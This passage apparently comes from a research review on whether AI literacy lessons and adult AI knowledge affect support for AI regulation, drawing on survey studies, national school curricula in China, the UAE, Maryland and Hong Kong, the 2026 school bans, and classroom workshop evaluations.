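Careless answering may matter more than any of this. About 39% of the sample failed an attention check that required them to tick only "Radio" and "TikTok" in a list of news sources. People who click at random will usually fail the quiz and will average about 4 on the regulation question, well below the whole sample's average of 5.28. Enough such people would make knowledge and support look linked even if neither affected the other. The low support among people who called AI neither a risk nor an opportunity may have a similar cause, since some people choose the middle answer out of habit. Lundgren and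 Tallberg repeated their main experiment with only attentive people and got similar results, but that check did not cover the link between knowledge and support.

Their analysis doesn't test for polarisation either. It estimates one difference for everybody, which amounts to leaving the K×G term out of the formula given earlier, so it can't show whether the gap between left and right is wider among people who know more. However, left and right barely differed on this question.

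### Regulation in general and safety rules in particular

People who agree that AI "requires regulation" may want rules mainly to help the industry grow. The main experiment in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* distinguished support for safety rules from support for rules that promote innovation. People chose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war. Each proposal aimed at either people's safety or innovation, put either governments or technology firms in charge, and applied either nationally or internationally. People were 12.5 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety rather than innovation.

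People who had answered all three factual questions correctly preferred safety to innovation about as much as everyone else did, but they had a stronger preference for governments rather than firms to make the rules. Greater knowledge was also associated with more support for regulation.

The same split is sharper between people of different social positions. Lundgren and Tallberg compared 1,632 people who had a high level of education, a high income and a professional or managerial job with 6,446 people who had none of these. The first group's preference for safety over innovation was 8.5 points smaller, and its preference for governments over firms was 8.6 points larger. Well-educated people and well-paid people agreed more strongly that AI needs regulation, but people who were both were less insistent that regulation should put safety first. If lessons made pupils think more like educated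 adults, their answers to a general question about regulation could become more supportive while their support for AI safety rules stayed the same.

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) examined support for tougher measures, using a survey of 1,099 American adults from the summer of 2023. The survey covered slowing AI development, through public campaigns or government regulation, and three bans: on AI smarter than humans, on data centres large enough to train it, and on sentient AI. Average support was 4.8 out of 7 for slowing AI down and 4.7 for the bans. Education did not predict support for either, although it was one of the strongest predictors of support in the seven-country survey.

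The two surveys took place more than two years apart and only one was limited to the United States, so the wording may not fully explain their different results. Still, whatever raises agreement with "AI requires regulation" may not also raise support for a ban.

### Willingness to use AI is a different outcome

Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, used much longer tests, with 17 or 25 questions, to study whether people who understand AI better are more willing to use it. In four small polls, between 64% and 74% of respondents predicted that they would be, and all 36 insurance executives the researchers asked said they would aim AI products at customers who knew more about AI.

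The results were mostly the opposite. Among 234 undergraduates, those with lower scores were more willing to use a chatbot for written assignments, such as a poem. In a representative sample of 1,006 American adults, those with lower scores more strongly preferred AI to a human for tasks such as inventing a recipe or a funny story. Each additional correct answer was associated with a preference for AI that was, on average, 0.10 points weaker on a seven-point scale.

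Tully and colleagues think that AI seems magical to people who don't know how it works. To them, a chatbot that writes a love poem seems to have feelings, while people who know that it reproduces patterns from its training data are less impressed. In the sample of 1,006 Americans, people with lower AI literacy scores agreed more often that AI "seems magical" or is like wizardry. But the researchers estimated that these perceptions accounted for only about a tenth to a third of the link between literacy and the preference for AI.

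A later study tested the explanation by asking 1,006 people about ten pairs of tasks from fields such as cooking, fashion and news. In each pair, only one task seemed to need human qualities. People with lower scores were again keener on AI for those tasks, such as writing an opinionated editorial, but people with higher scores were keener on it for the other tasks, such as checking facts and sources. A lesson that makes AI seem less magical might therefore lead pupils to use it less for some things and more for others.

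None of the seven studies measured support for regulation. Willingness to use AI is a poor substitute, because it is a choice about one's own work, while support for regulation is a view about what companies, employers and other people should be allowed to do. A girl who won't let a chatbot write her poems because she likes writing them may have no opinion on whether developers should have to pass safety audits. A programmer who uses AI all day may want audits because he sees how often it makes mistakes.

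Other findings from the same research could easily lead one to guess the wrong direction for the link between AI knowledge and support for regulation. Tully and colleagues asked 1,000 people recruited online about fears that AI would turn against humans, make them obsolete or cost them their humanity. People who answered five more of the 17 test questions correctly scored, on average, about 0.45 points lower on a seven-point scale of fear, and rated what AI can do about 0.35 points higher. In a follow-up to another study, people with higher test scores also thought it more ethical to use AI for a range of tasks.

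We might guess from people's answers about AI use alone that those who understand AI are warier of it and want more rules, but we might guess from the same people's answers about fear alone that they want fewer.

Tully and colleagues measured what people already knew about AI rather than trying to teach them, because they thought AI literacy would be hard to change in a short study. They left the effect of teaching to later research. One of their seven studies compared 27 countries instead of testing individuals, using an index of AI jobs, online programming and course-taking. That index probably reflects the size of each country's AI profession more than what the public knows.

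### Feeling informed and seeing a danger

Many surveys measure knowledge only by asking people how much they know. In *Understanding support for AI regulation*, Andrea Cremaschi, Dae-Jin Lee and Manuele Leonelli analysed June 2023 telephone interviews with 1,506 people in Germany, some as young as 14. About 90% said there should be legal requirements for AI.

How well informed people felt barely predicted whether they were among these 90%. On the index the researchers used to rank predictors, people's view of the European Union's planned rules scored 32.9%, how they intended to vote 13.4%, and whether they had recently come across AI in the media 12.3%. Feeling informed and being interested in AI each scored 0.5%, and education scored 0.3%. People who felt better informed were, however, more likely to have heard of the EU's plans. The researchers estimated from their model that 32% of people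 who felt very well informed had heard of them, compared with 14% of those who felt very poorly informed.

But when nine in ten people say yes to a yes-or-no question, the answers vary too little for any predictor to explain much. The survey also included a question about whether the planned EU rules were strict enough, and answers to it varied more. By the model's estimates, 48% of those who strongly feared that AI would become uncontrollable thought the rules too lax, compared with 17% of those who strongly rejected that fear. Questions about strictness or particular rules would suit a study of pupils better than a question about whether AI should have any legal limits.

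The 2023 American survey found an even closer link between seeing AI as dangerous and wanting rules. Bullock and colleagues measured perceived risk with four statements, including that AI is likely to cause human extinction and that it may harm future generations. People who scored one standard deviation higher on this measure scored, on average, 0.49 standard deviations higher on support for slowing AI down (about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale) and 0.59 higher on support for bans (about 1.0 point). These figures control for demographics and for trust in government, companies and AI systems. Adding perceived risk to the analysis raised the share of variation in support that it explained to 46%, from between 20% and 28%.

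Some of that link may arise because some people tend to agree with whatever a survey puts to them. All four statements about risk and all three about bans were worded so that agreeing meant more concern or more support, so these people would score high on both. The link with slowing AI down is a little less likely to be distorted in this way, because agreeing with one of its three statements meant less support. The researchers ran a standard check for this distortion and found no sign that it was severe, but they acknowledged that the check cannot rule it out.

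Bullock and colleagues measured familiarity with AI rather than knowledge of it, by asking people how often they used AI or came across news and stories about it. People who did so more often were less supportive of slowing AI down, but their support for bans was no different once the researchers allowed for other characteristics.

Liu, Makady and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,252 people for *When citizens support AI policies*. They described a chain in which AI news leads people to discuss AI, discussion increases their AI literacy, and literacy increases their support for AI policies and regulation. The strength of the chain depended on people's "AI efficacy", roughly how capable they feel of dealing with AI. The order of the links comes from the researchers' theory, and people who already want regulation could instead be following AI news more closely.

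Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, experience, and innovation*, linked Americans' concern about AI to several characteristics, including experience with a language model, trust in science, and whether people prefer caution to unrestricted innovation. A preference for caution could easily affect support for rules regardless of what a person knows about AI, but few surveys of AI knowledge measure it.

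### What else could produce the link

Education, age and interest in technology may each affect what people know about AI and what they think about regulating it. Lundgren and Tallberg controlled for education and age, but not for interest in technology. The invented example below shows how much this omission could matter.

Suppose half of all adults are interested in public affairs and technology. Interested adults follow the news, so 40% of them know the answers to a short quiz about AI, compared with 10% of the others. Their average support for regulation is also higher, at 5.60 compared with 4.95. In this example, knowledge itself has no effect on anyone's opinion.

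Out of every 100 people, 20 interested and 5 uninterested people will pass the quiz, and 30 interested and 45 uninterested people will fail it. The averages are then:

Passed: (20 × 5.60 + 5 × 4.95) / 25 = 5.47

Failed: (30 × 5.60 + 45 × 4.95) / 75 = 5.21

In this scenario, the people who pass support regulation 0.26 points more, as in the seven-country survey, and the overall average is about the same as in that survey. Yet teaching everyone the answers would not change anyone's support. The German survey is some evidence against this scenario, because interest in AI hardly predicted support there. But that survey's question was yes-or-no, so it could not distinguish somewhat agreeing from strongly agreeing. Interest in politics or in the news generally might also matter more than interest in AI.

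The difference of 0.26 is between people who see AI as equally risky, so it leaves out any effect that lessons could have on support by changing how risky AI seems. The results on fear suggest that learning about AI might make it seem less threatening. Average support is 0.63 points higher among people who see AI as more of a risk than among those who see it as more of an opportunity. If their views of risk cause all of that difference, lessons that moved one person in ten from the first group to the second would lower average support by about 0.06 points. The lessons would have to move about four people in ten to cancel the 0.26.

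That calculation assumes that both differences are causal, which the survey cannot establish. It still shows why researchers should report the link between knowledge and support both with and without adjusting for perceived risk. Lessons may raise or lower perceived risk, depending on what they cover, so the full effect of teaching on support could be larger or smaller than the difference in the table.

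### Giving people information

Random assignment deals with differences in people's interest in AI, but many experiments on AI opinion vary how researchers present the subject rather than how much people know about it.

AI may help to cut pollution, but it also uses a lot of energy. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) presented these effects in a positive or a negative light to a representative sample of 2,142 Americans, then measured their beliefs, policy preferences and intended behaviour. Both versions gave people information and differed only in slant, so comparing them isolates the effect of emphasis. This is relevant to schools, because a teacher with one hour for the subject has to decide how much of it to spend on electricity use. However, the comparison does not show whether pupils who understand AI better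 want more rules.

Prior knowledge may change how people respond to an argument. Bullock and colleagues describe an experiment by Heinrich and Witko (2024) in which a message presenting AI as a threat to jobs raised support for regulation among people who knew more about technology. Perhaps these people found it easier to believe that a machine could do the work. If so, AI lessons might make pupils more responsive to arguments for regulation that they hear later, even if their opinions haven't changed by the end of the course.

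Something other than knowledge could explain this result. The researchers randomly chose who saw the message, but participants already differed in how much they knew about technology. The more knowledgeable ones will also have differed from the rest in education and probably in the kind of work they did. To test whether knowledge itself makes people more responsive, researchers would have to teach a random half of the sample about technology first, then show everyone the message.

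People can want government action on AI without knowing much about it. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) ran a survey experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to explain why AI had not yet become a strongly polarising political issue. They found limited factual knowledge of AI and automation, widespread pessimism about AI's effect on jobs, and substantial demand for government action. This fits poorly with a simple deficit model, in which people don't support regulation because they lack knowledge. Where demand is already high, lessons may have more effect on which rules people want than on whether they want any.

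Knowing how AI works may also not be enough to judge policies on jobs. Whether a ban on automating some kind of work would protect wages is mainly a question of economics, so a pupil could do well in a test on machine learning and still have little basis for judging such a ban. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* is a trial that a Cornell University researcher registered in June 2026 to study whether economic literacy affects attitudes, beliefs and policy preferences about AI's impact on labour markets and inequality.

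Boffa and colleagues also recorded whether people signed petitions on Change.org. Signing takes more commitment than ticking a box, so it can help to separate firm support from polite agreement. *Translating AI literacy into public participation in AI policy*, a survey experiment with 2,000 American adults, deals with political activity more directly. It examines whether AI literacy affects participation in AI policy through people's confidence with AI, their trust in it, how relevant they think it is to them, and their sense of civic duty. It was on the programme of a conference in April 2026, but the programme entry gives no results. Even a clear increase in participation would not show whether people wanted more regulation, since those who feel newly able to take part could either support or oppose a rule.

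## What do national AI curricula teach about risks and rules?

The adults in those surveys learned about AI from work, the news and other people. A ministry or school board chooses what pupils learn, so the effect of AI lessons on support for rules will depend partly on what the lessons cover. Official curricula concentrate on how AI works and how to use it. They usually include harms such as bias and misinformation, but they rarely require pupils to evaluate regulation, and their published goals omit catastrophic risks.

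### Ages, hours and legal force

China plans to teach AI to nearly all its pupils by 2030, according to the Chinese Ministry of Education's *Strengthening Artificial Intelligence Education in Primary and Secondary Schools* (2024). Younger primary pupils are to try AI out, older primary and junior high school pupils are to understand and apply it, and senior high school pupils are to create projects with it. The ministry also wanted a "talent reserve" for new industries.

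*China issues guidelines to promote AI education in primary and secondary schools* (People's Daily, 2025) summarises two further documents that the ministry issued in May 2025. One is a guide to lessons about AI. The other covers the use of generative AI (systems such as chatbots that produce text or images) and bars primary pupils from using open-ended generative tools on their own.

Required class hours vary within China. Beijing has required at least eight a year since September 2025, according to the Australian Department of Education's *China's approach to AI Education in Schools (Year 1-12)* (2025). Guangdong province requires at least six a year in grades 1 to 4, ten a year in grades 5 to 9, and one every two weeks in grades 10 and 11. By the end of grade 9, these minimums add up to 72 hours in Beijing and 74 in Guangdong. In Guangdong's capital, the Guangzhou Education Bureau requires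 one class period every two weeks in grades 3 to 8, or about 20 a year if the school year has 40 weeks. The Chinese Ministry of Education's *"AI + Education" Action Plan* (2026) calls for schools nationwide to offer AI courses "fully" and for clear class-hour requirements at each stage of schooling.

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) made AI an official subject in public schools, from kindergarten to grade 12, in the 2025–26 school year, as Aletihad's *Ministry of Education introduces AI curriculum in public schools* (2025) reported. It is compulsory from the age of four, according to Education Middle East's *UAE public schools to teach AI from KG to Grade 12*. The education minister, Sarah Al Amiri, said in Hit 96.7's *UAE to introduce AI in public school curriculum* that it would need no additional class time because teachers would cover it within an existing subject, Computing, Creative Design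 and Innovation. About 1,000 teachers were to teach it, according to Gulf News' *UAE schools to introduce AI curriculum in new academic year*, and about 300,000 pupils were to take it, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE moves to embed AI learning across entire school system*.

The United States has no national curriculum, and many states have relied on guidance about AI. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (2026) analyses documents from 35 states. Such guidance is usually not binding, although agencies sometimes turn it into rules later, as the Department of Justice did with standards for accessible websites.

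Maryland's governor approved the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Ready Schools Act* (2026) on 26 May 2026, according to the legislative tracker BillTrack50. The act requires the state's education department to add AI literacy to its standards for computer science and workforce preparation, from kindergarten to grade 12, by 1 June 2027. It does not require a separate AI course or a minimum number of hours. Each local school system must also have its own AI policy within 120 days of the state releasing guidance. According to Conduit Street's *Deadline for AI Policies in Local Schools Approaches in Maryland* (2026), most of these deadlines were expected to fall in September 2026. For now, pupils in Maryland are therefore more likely to encounter a school policy on using AI than a lesson required by the law.

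Hong Kong is still trying out a new technology curriculum for primary schools. Its Education Bureau published an AI literacy framework in June 2026 and planned to publish the curriculum during the 2026–27 school year. In the trial version, teachers mostly demonstrate AI to the youngest pupils, who use it only under guidance. Older primary pupils begin to learn how AI works and use it in their studies under supervision. The bureau warns against "outsourcing" one's thinking to AI.

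| Place | Pupils | Time | Requirement | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Primary and secondary | Varies locally | Near-universal teaching by 2030 | Guides issued in 2025, action plan in April 2026 |
| Beijing | Primary and secondary | At least 8 class hours a year | Compulsory for schools | Teaching began in September 2025 |
| UAE | Age 4 to grade 12, public schools | Part of an existing subject | Compulsory | Teaching began in 2025–26 |
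| Maryland | Kindergarten to grade 12 | No minimum | AI literacy must be in state standards | Standards due by June 2027 |
| Hong Kong | Primary | No figure in the trial guidance's overview | Schools can try out the material | Curriculum due in 2026–27 |

Eight hours a year may be enough to change opinions, since the gun control experiment described earlier found a modest shift a month after a single session of up to 25 minutes. How pupils use the time probably matters more than the number of hours. Beijing's curriculum has three areas: understanding AI, applying it, and ethics and social responsibility. If schools divide the time equally, ethics gets fewer than three class hours a year.

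### How AI works, how to use it and what can go wrong

The most detailed public list of learning goals is the AILit Framework of the European Commission and the OECD, which ministries and teachers can adapt. It has 19 competences in four domains, called Engage with AI, Create with AI, Manage AI and Shape AI. Each competence has a goal and a classroom activity at basic, intermediate and advanced level, and teachers can fit the activities into existing subjects. The Commission and the OECD published a draft in May 2025 and received comments from more than 2,000 people in over 100 countries, according to Rowe.

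The table compares goals from the framework, the Australian Department of Education's summary of China's 2025 guide, and the UAE minister's description of her country's subject. Maryland's law sets no detailed goals for pupils, so its row shows what the state's teacher training and guidance must cover.

| | How AI works | How to use it | Harms and ethics | Laws and politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
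| AILit Framework | "explain how different AI systems work" | "Decide whether to use AI systems based on the nature of the task" | "Explain how AI could be used to amplify societal biases" | "identify policies and strategies that promote responsible AI use and development" |
| China | "machine learning basics and how data and algorithms interact" | "Apply AI to real-world problems" | "evaluating risks like misinformation in generative applications" | "examining AI sovereignty within national tech strategies" |
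| UAE | "data and algorithms" | "software application" | "ethical awareness in AI" | "AI policies and social engagement" |
| Maryland | How AI works, plus basic vocabulary | Effective classroom uses | Privacy, security, cheating and overdependence | How privacy and accessibility standards apply to AI in schools |

The technical content is much the same everywhere. Pupils learn that AI systems find patterns in data, and that the data affects the result. In one AILit activity, a child plays a robot that sorts pictures of rubbish by fixed rules, and the class watches what happens when a picture doesn't fit the rules. The pupils then discuss how a system that learns from data could do better.

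Lessons on harms vary more. European and Chinese materials both cover face recognition, for example, but in different ways. In an AILit activity on bias, pupils explore why it works less well for some groups and discuss what could happen when someone uses it to make decisions. Huang and Li, reporting for the Chinese news site Huanqiu, describe a Beijing school where ten- and eleven-year-olds make faces at a camera to see whether AI recognises happiness, surprise and anger. Pupils in the senior classes study the algorithms and try to build a program that registers attendance by scanning faces. The younger children also learn how to use AI safely. Still, pupils who build a face scanner for their own school may well form different views on whether the police should use one than pupils who study its errors.

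These differences may come from a single lesson as much as from national policy. The AILit Framework also has activities in which pupils generate images or design a recycling tool, and a Beijing teacher may spend an hour on bias. What teachers have time to teach may also be quite different from the goals officials publish.

### Do pupils weigh up regulation?

Pupils have few opportunities to consider AI laws, even in the AILit Framework. None of its 57 activities has them argue for or against a specific AI law. In one of the activities closest to this, older pupils research the environmental effects of AI and data centres in different communities, then identify policies that would encourage responsible use. In another, they compare art made by a person, by an AI system and by the two together, and consider what copyright should protect. A lesson on how social media recommendations may influence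 voters covers politics but not rules for AI.

The framework nevertheless lists as knowledge the opinion that AI systems "should be understood, audited and regulated" so that they do as much good and as little harm as possible. This statement appears under only one competence, on improving AI for the benefit of society. The activities there involve better study tools, a system that predicts demand for library books, and health alerts for people with asthma, so a teacher could complete all three without mentioning an audit or a law.

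The statement that AI should be regulated is a judgement about policy, even though many people agree with it. If a test of AI literacy counted agreement as a correct answer, pupils who scored well would support regulation more, whether or not learning about AI had changed their minds. Miller's definition of scientific literacy had the same flaw. To measure how AI lessons affect support for rules, researchers would therefore need to put that statement in the opinion survey instead of the knowledge test.

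China's senior high school goals include more politics than the AILit activities do. Pupils are to learn about AI's effects on "smart cities and national security", consider how AI fits into national technology strategy, and balance innovation against ethical risks. A class could use these goals to debate whether the state should restrict some uses of AI, or to learn why China needs its own AI industry. In its 2024 notice, the Ministry of Education also encourages schools to hold AI debates, as part of a programme of festivals and exhibitions, but does not suggest a topic.

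The UAE's curriculum gives the subject the most explicit place. One of its seven areas is "AI policies and social engagement", though Middle East AI News calls it "policies and community engagement". Either title could cover lessons that compare regulations or lessons on the government's own AI strategy. The prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, said pupils should learn about AI's risks, ethics and effects on society, as well as technical skills.

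In Maryland, the main aim is to prepare pupils for work. Katie Fry Hester, the state senator who sponsored the Senate bill, expects future nurses, teachers and mechanics all to use AI tools. She told Cecil TV that pupils need to understand "the fundamentals of how [the tools] work, when to trust them" (*Maryland school districts face fall deadline to set AI policies*). Pupils who know when to trust a tool can decide whether to use it, but they need other knowledge to judge whether its maker should have to test it before release.

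### Large-scale and catastrophic risks

Curricula cover some harms that affect whole societies. The AILit Framework includes disinformation, biased decisions and the carbon emissions from building and running AI systems. Pupils also consider physical danger when they watch videos of self-driving cars and discuss when a person should override the algorithm.

None of the framework's activities covers the more extreme risks, such as AI helping someone to build a weapon or attack a power grid, or people losing control of an advanced system. The Chinese goals in the Australian summary and the seven UAE areas don't name these risks either, although a teacher could discuss them under national security or ethics. There may be good reasons to leave them out for young children, who could find them frightening, and experts disagree about how likely they are. But senior pupils already study other frightening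 and disputed subjects, such as nuclear war and climate change.

Leaving out risks such as loss of control matters because many AI safety rules are meant to address them. In the 2023 American survey, people who took such risks seriously were much more supportive of bans. A course that covers bias but not loss of control gives pupils little reason to change their minds about a ban on AI smarter than humans.

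One part of the AILit Framework may even make such warnings seem less plausible. It teaches the youngest learners that AI is "a nonhuman tool" without real understanding, and teaches older ones to describe it without human traits. This is useful when a child thinks that a chatbot has feelings. The framework also lists as knowledge that AI lacks critical thinking and originality, which is much more disputable. A pupil who learns this as fact could reasonably conclude that nobody needs to worry about AI that pursues its own goals. A system can cause harm without feelings or understanding, but a teacher would have to make that point separately.

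### UNESCO's framework and the PISA test

Many countries can also draw on the *AI competency framework for students* (2024), written by Fengchun Miao and Kelly Shiohira and published by UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency. Its four headings are a human-centred way of thinking, the ethics of AI, AI techniques and applications, and the design of AI systems, each covered at three levels: understand, apply and create. Mu, Xie and Hu (2026), who study how to run AI courses in Chinese schools, cite it as detailed guidance for countries building their own curricula. Ethics has a larger share of the headings than in China's 2025 guide, where it is part of a heading on values. But pupils can spend years learning to use AI ethically without trying to decide what the law should allow.

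An international test may soon influence lessons more than either framework. PISA, the OECD's regular survey of 15-year-olds, will assess media and AI literacy in 2029. *Navigating an Evolving Digital World* (Vargas-Madriz, Piacentini and colleagues, 2026) sets out a first draft of what it will cover. The test is meant to show whether young people can deal with media platforms and AI "proactively, critically and responsibly", according to Media and Learning's *OECD releases first draft of the PISA 2029 MAIL Assessment Framework*. ACER (2026), the Australian research organisation that will run the survey, expects more than 90 countries and economies to take part. It plans a field trial in 2028, according to The Educator's *World's biggest education test to assess students on AI literacy*.

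Governments pay attention to PISA rankings, so whatever the test covers is likely to get more time in class. Critics object that the OECD is making AI literacy a priority before educators have agreed on what it is or shown that pupils need it. Supporters can answer that teenagers already use AI. The test could compare pupils' AI skills across dozens of countries, but a high score would not show whether a pupil wants stricter rules.

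### Who writes the lessons

AI companies have a direct role in several programmes. According to Middle East AI News, the UAE's education ministry developed its AI subject with two higher education institutions and two AI companies, AI71 and Presight, which belongs to the Abu Dhabi technology group G42. China's education ministry tells schools to develop courses with AI companies and encourages them to recruit part-time teachers from technology firms. Local governments are to invest in the lessons and schools must budget for them, but the ministry also wants outside donations. CodeAI, the American organisation formerly called Code.org, supported the work on the AILit Framework. Companies also offer materials directly to schools. Kennedy (2026), in *AI Literacy Review*, lists Google's AI Quest among the teaching tools for young people.

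A company that sells AI gains when pupils become regular users, so its staff may be more comfortable writing a lesson on getting good results from a chatbot than one on whether the government should restrict it. Critics of the wider AI literacy movement think policymakers have accepted the industry's sense of urgency and assumed that schools must adapt to the technology.

In its blueprint for AI literacy among teenagers (2025), OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, argues that young people should learn to use AI effectively, examine its answers critically and reduce its risks. It wants schools to keep teaching history, civics, mathematics and science rigorously, so that pupils know enough to question AI's answers. It also says that AI will never replace teachers, and has made a free version of ChatGPT for them. OpenAI also wants teenagers to have broad access to AI at home, at school and as they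 prepare for work, which is in its commercial interest.

The blueprint describes several kinds of protection: product safeguards, parental controls, and teenagers' own understanding. A law on what companies may release would be another. If pupils hear only about protections that companies and families provide, they may come to see safety as a matter of good products and careful users.

The AILit Framework also concentrates on users, and two public bodies are responsible for it, so lessons can have this emphasis even when no company wrote them. The framework links each of its 19 competences to attitudes that pupils should develop. The most common is "responsible", which is attached to 13 of them. In most of these cases the responsible person is the pupil, who should check an answer or credit an artist. Some activities, though, examine the choices of companies and institutions.

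The UAE worked with AI companies and still made room for ethics and policy, so the list of partners alone is not enough to infer bias. *Schools are starting to teach AI literacy* (The Star, 2026) reports that many US schools treat AI literacy as a way to help children see chatbots' flaws. It also describes teachers in Charleston, South Carolina, discussing how to bring AI into the classroom. A better test of bias would be to compare how much time company-made and independent lessons for the same age group spend on using AI, on its harms and on the duties of developers.

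### The bans of 2026

The two largest American school districts were restricting pupils' use of AI tools while some governments were adding AI to the timetable. On 2 September 2026, New York City's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, announced a ban on generative AI tools for pupils from preschool to eighth grade, when they are about 13. High schools may make limited use of them. According to Chalkbeat's *What to know about NYC's new AI ban and screen time limits* (2026), officials were switching off AI features in 38 software programs but had not named the programs, and the city had little data on how much AI its schools were using. Los Angeles went further and restricted AI tools for all pupils during the 2026–27 school year while it reviewed its policies.

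*A summer of AI bans in schools* (Merod, 2026) reports that parents, teachers and other residents had campaigned for a pause in both cities. People worried about pupils' data and well-being and doubted that AI improved learning. Some education technology experts feared that other districts would copy the bans. Experts in the field had told senators in June that schools lacked the federal resources to introduce AI well.

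Schools can teach pupils about AI even if they ban AI tools. A teacher can explain on a whiteboard how a chatbot chooses its next word, and many of the AILit activities need no AI at all. In China, primary school pupils have AI lessons but may not use open-ended generators independently. Pupils can also use an AI tutor in every mathematics lesson without learning anything about how it works. The Chinese Ministry of Education's *Guide to Using Generative Artificial Intelligence in Primary and Secondary Schools* (2025) is mainly about using AI as a teaching tool.

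Researchers who compare schools with and without "AI education" therefore need to record whether pupils had lessons about AI or used it in their schoolwork. A study that mixes the two might find no change in support for rules if lessons raised support and daily use lowered it. Researchers also need to ask about use outside school, since 70% of American teenagers in a 2026 survey by the charity Common Sense Media said they used AI for schoolwork, according to *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education*. A school ban may reduce that use, but it can't stop pupils from using AI on their phones for homework.

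The bans may also teach pupils about regulation. A twelve-year-old in New York has now seen adults argue over an AI rule and a public authority impose one. Some pupils may conclude that such rules are normal, and others that they are annoying. If supporters of different parties take opposite sides on the bans, pupils may also associate AI rules with one party.

### What each kind of content might do to support for rules

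Everything that follows is inferred from the content of the curricula and from evidence about adults, most of which shows correlation rather than the effect of teaching.

Lessons on how AI works could raise or lower support for AI rules. Adults who knew more about AI were slightly more supportive of regulation in one survey, but less afraid of AI in another. Pupils who learn why AI makes mistakes may therefore want companies to test their products, while pupils who learn that AI is only a tool may see less need for a ban on very advanced systems. These two effects could cancel out in a survey that asked only whether "AI requires regulation".

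Lessons on using AI seem more likely to weaken support for slowing it down, since American adults who were more familiar with AI supported this less. But most of those adults had chosen to use AI, unlike pupils in a compulsory class. Some pupils may find the tools disappointing, especially if the teacher makes them check every answer.

Lessons on harms seem more likely to raise support, because people who see AI as dangerous are much more likely to want it restricted. The effect would probably be greatest for rules that address the harm taught. A class on deepfakes might increase support for labels on AI-made videos, and a class on biased face recognition might increase support for audits or limits on police use. There is little reason to expect either class to change support for rules against catastrophic risks. A list of possible harms and benefits could also divide pupils by their values,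 as the two paragraphs on nanotechnology divided American adults.

Lessons on laws and politics would probably reduce the number of pupils who say they are unsure. If a teacher presents regulation as something experts agree on, most of those pupils may come to support it. If the class hears the best arguments on both sides, support and opposition could both grow. Pupils who learn about AI mainly as a matter of national strength, as some of China's senior high school goals suggest, might want strong government control of AI but oppose any rule that would slow it down.

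## Do AI lessons change what pupils think of AI and its regulation?

After AI lessons, pupils usually say they know more about AI, but their opinions of it hardly change. No published evaluation appears to have measured school pupils' views on AI regulation both before and after lessons. The nearest evidence comes from university students. American computing students wanted more protection from AI after three lectures. Among Chinese undergraduates, opinions on AI policy became less extreme after a taught course and more extreme after six weeks of independent reading.

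### One day of lessons in Australia

*AI Literacy, Safety Awareness, and STEM Career Aspirations of Australian Secondary Students* (Bergh, Vassar and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a one-day workshop by Day of AI Australia, a charity that offers schools free lessons. The pupils were aged 12 to 17 and came from three government schools in New South Wales. They all had a lesson on how AI learns from data and one on AI ethics. Depending on their school's timetable, they then had either two lessons on safety, privacy and misinformation or one on careers. The researchers surveyed 205 pupils before the lessons and 163 after. The paper forms were anonymous, so the researchers couldn't match each pupil's answers from the two surveys.

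Pupils rated their own knowledge of AI much higher after the workshop. The effect size, r, was .445. An r of 0 means no difference, and researchers usually call .3 medium and .5 large. If you picked one pupil at random from each survey, the pupil from the later survey would report more knowledge about three times in four, counting ties as half. Pupils also said they better understood how AI systems learn (r = .399) and why those systems can be biased or wrong (r = .302).

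These are all self-ratings, but one question came close to testing knowledge by asking which of eight products use AI. The share of pupils who chose Netflix rose from 38.5% to 65.6%, and the share for Spotify rose from 60.5% to 76.7%. The shares for a calculator and a microwave barely rose, so pupils had not simply become more likely to tick every box.

Pupils' opinions of AI changed much less. Of the five questions on opinions, only the one about AI and jobs showed a significant change, and only just (p = .049, r = .106). With five questions, there is nearly a one in four chance that at least one will cross the usual 5% threshold by luck. Answers on whether AI will have a positive effect on society did not change significantly (p = .090, r = .094), nor did answers about using AI tools at school (p = .768). The survey had no question about regulation.

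Pupils may still have changed their minds in opposite directions, which would leave the typical answer almost unchanged. To detect this, researchers would have to match each pupil's two answers, or at least report how widely the answers varied each time.

The gains in knowledge are also uncertain, because there was no comparison group and 35 pupils did not hand in the second survey. If those pupils learned little, the remaining answers make the workshop look more effective than it was. Two of the three schools were girls' schools, so boys made up only about a quarter of the sample. The charity also helped evaluate its own lessons.

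### More careful use without a clear change of opinion

For *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) ran a two-hour workshop for pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French middle school. The pupils learned how chatbots generate text and why a fluent answer can be wrong, then practised judging answers and improving their questions. Two days later, 76 of them and a comparison group of 40 pupils from other classes solved six science problems with a chatbot's help.

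Each problem came with a suggested question for the chatbot, and half of these questions left out something important. Pupils who had attended the workshop used the faulty questions 51.5% of the time, compared with 66.7% for pupils who had not. When they used one, they were about twice as likely as the other pupils to ask the chatbot a follow-up question (59.2% against 27.9%). They also scored slightly higher on the problems, averaging 11.4 out of 20 against 10.3.

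The "regulation" in the paper's subtitle means pupils' control over their own use of chatbots, not law, so the paper isn't evidence about support for AI rules.

The workshop group also answered questions about AI before and after the workshop, on topics such as trust, usefulness and fairness. Scores for general attitude and for fairness and ethics rose slightly, but neither change remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing six scores. The comparison pupils answered these questions only once, so even a larger change might have had a cause other than the workshop.

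Across both groups, pupils' answers to these questions did not correlate with their results on the science problems (r = .01). What pupils say about AI may therefore be a poor guide to how well they use it. A lesson can also make pupils more careful with a chatbot without changing their overall opinion of AI.

The groups may have differed from the start, because classes were chosen to attend based on the school's timetable rather than at random. Another 27 pupils went to the workshop but missed the test.

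Longer AI courses may not teach pupils more than short ones. *Bridging the Digital Divide* (2025) compared an eight-week course with a four-hour workshop for low-achieving secondary pupils in Hong Kong, and AI literacy improved equally in both. Pupils improved most at writing instructions for AI and judging its output, neither of which requires a view on what companies should be allowed to do.

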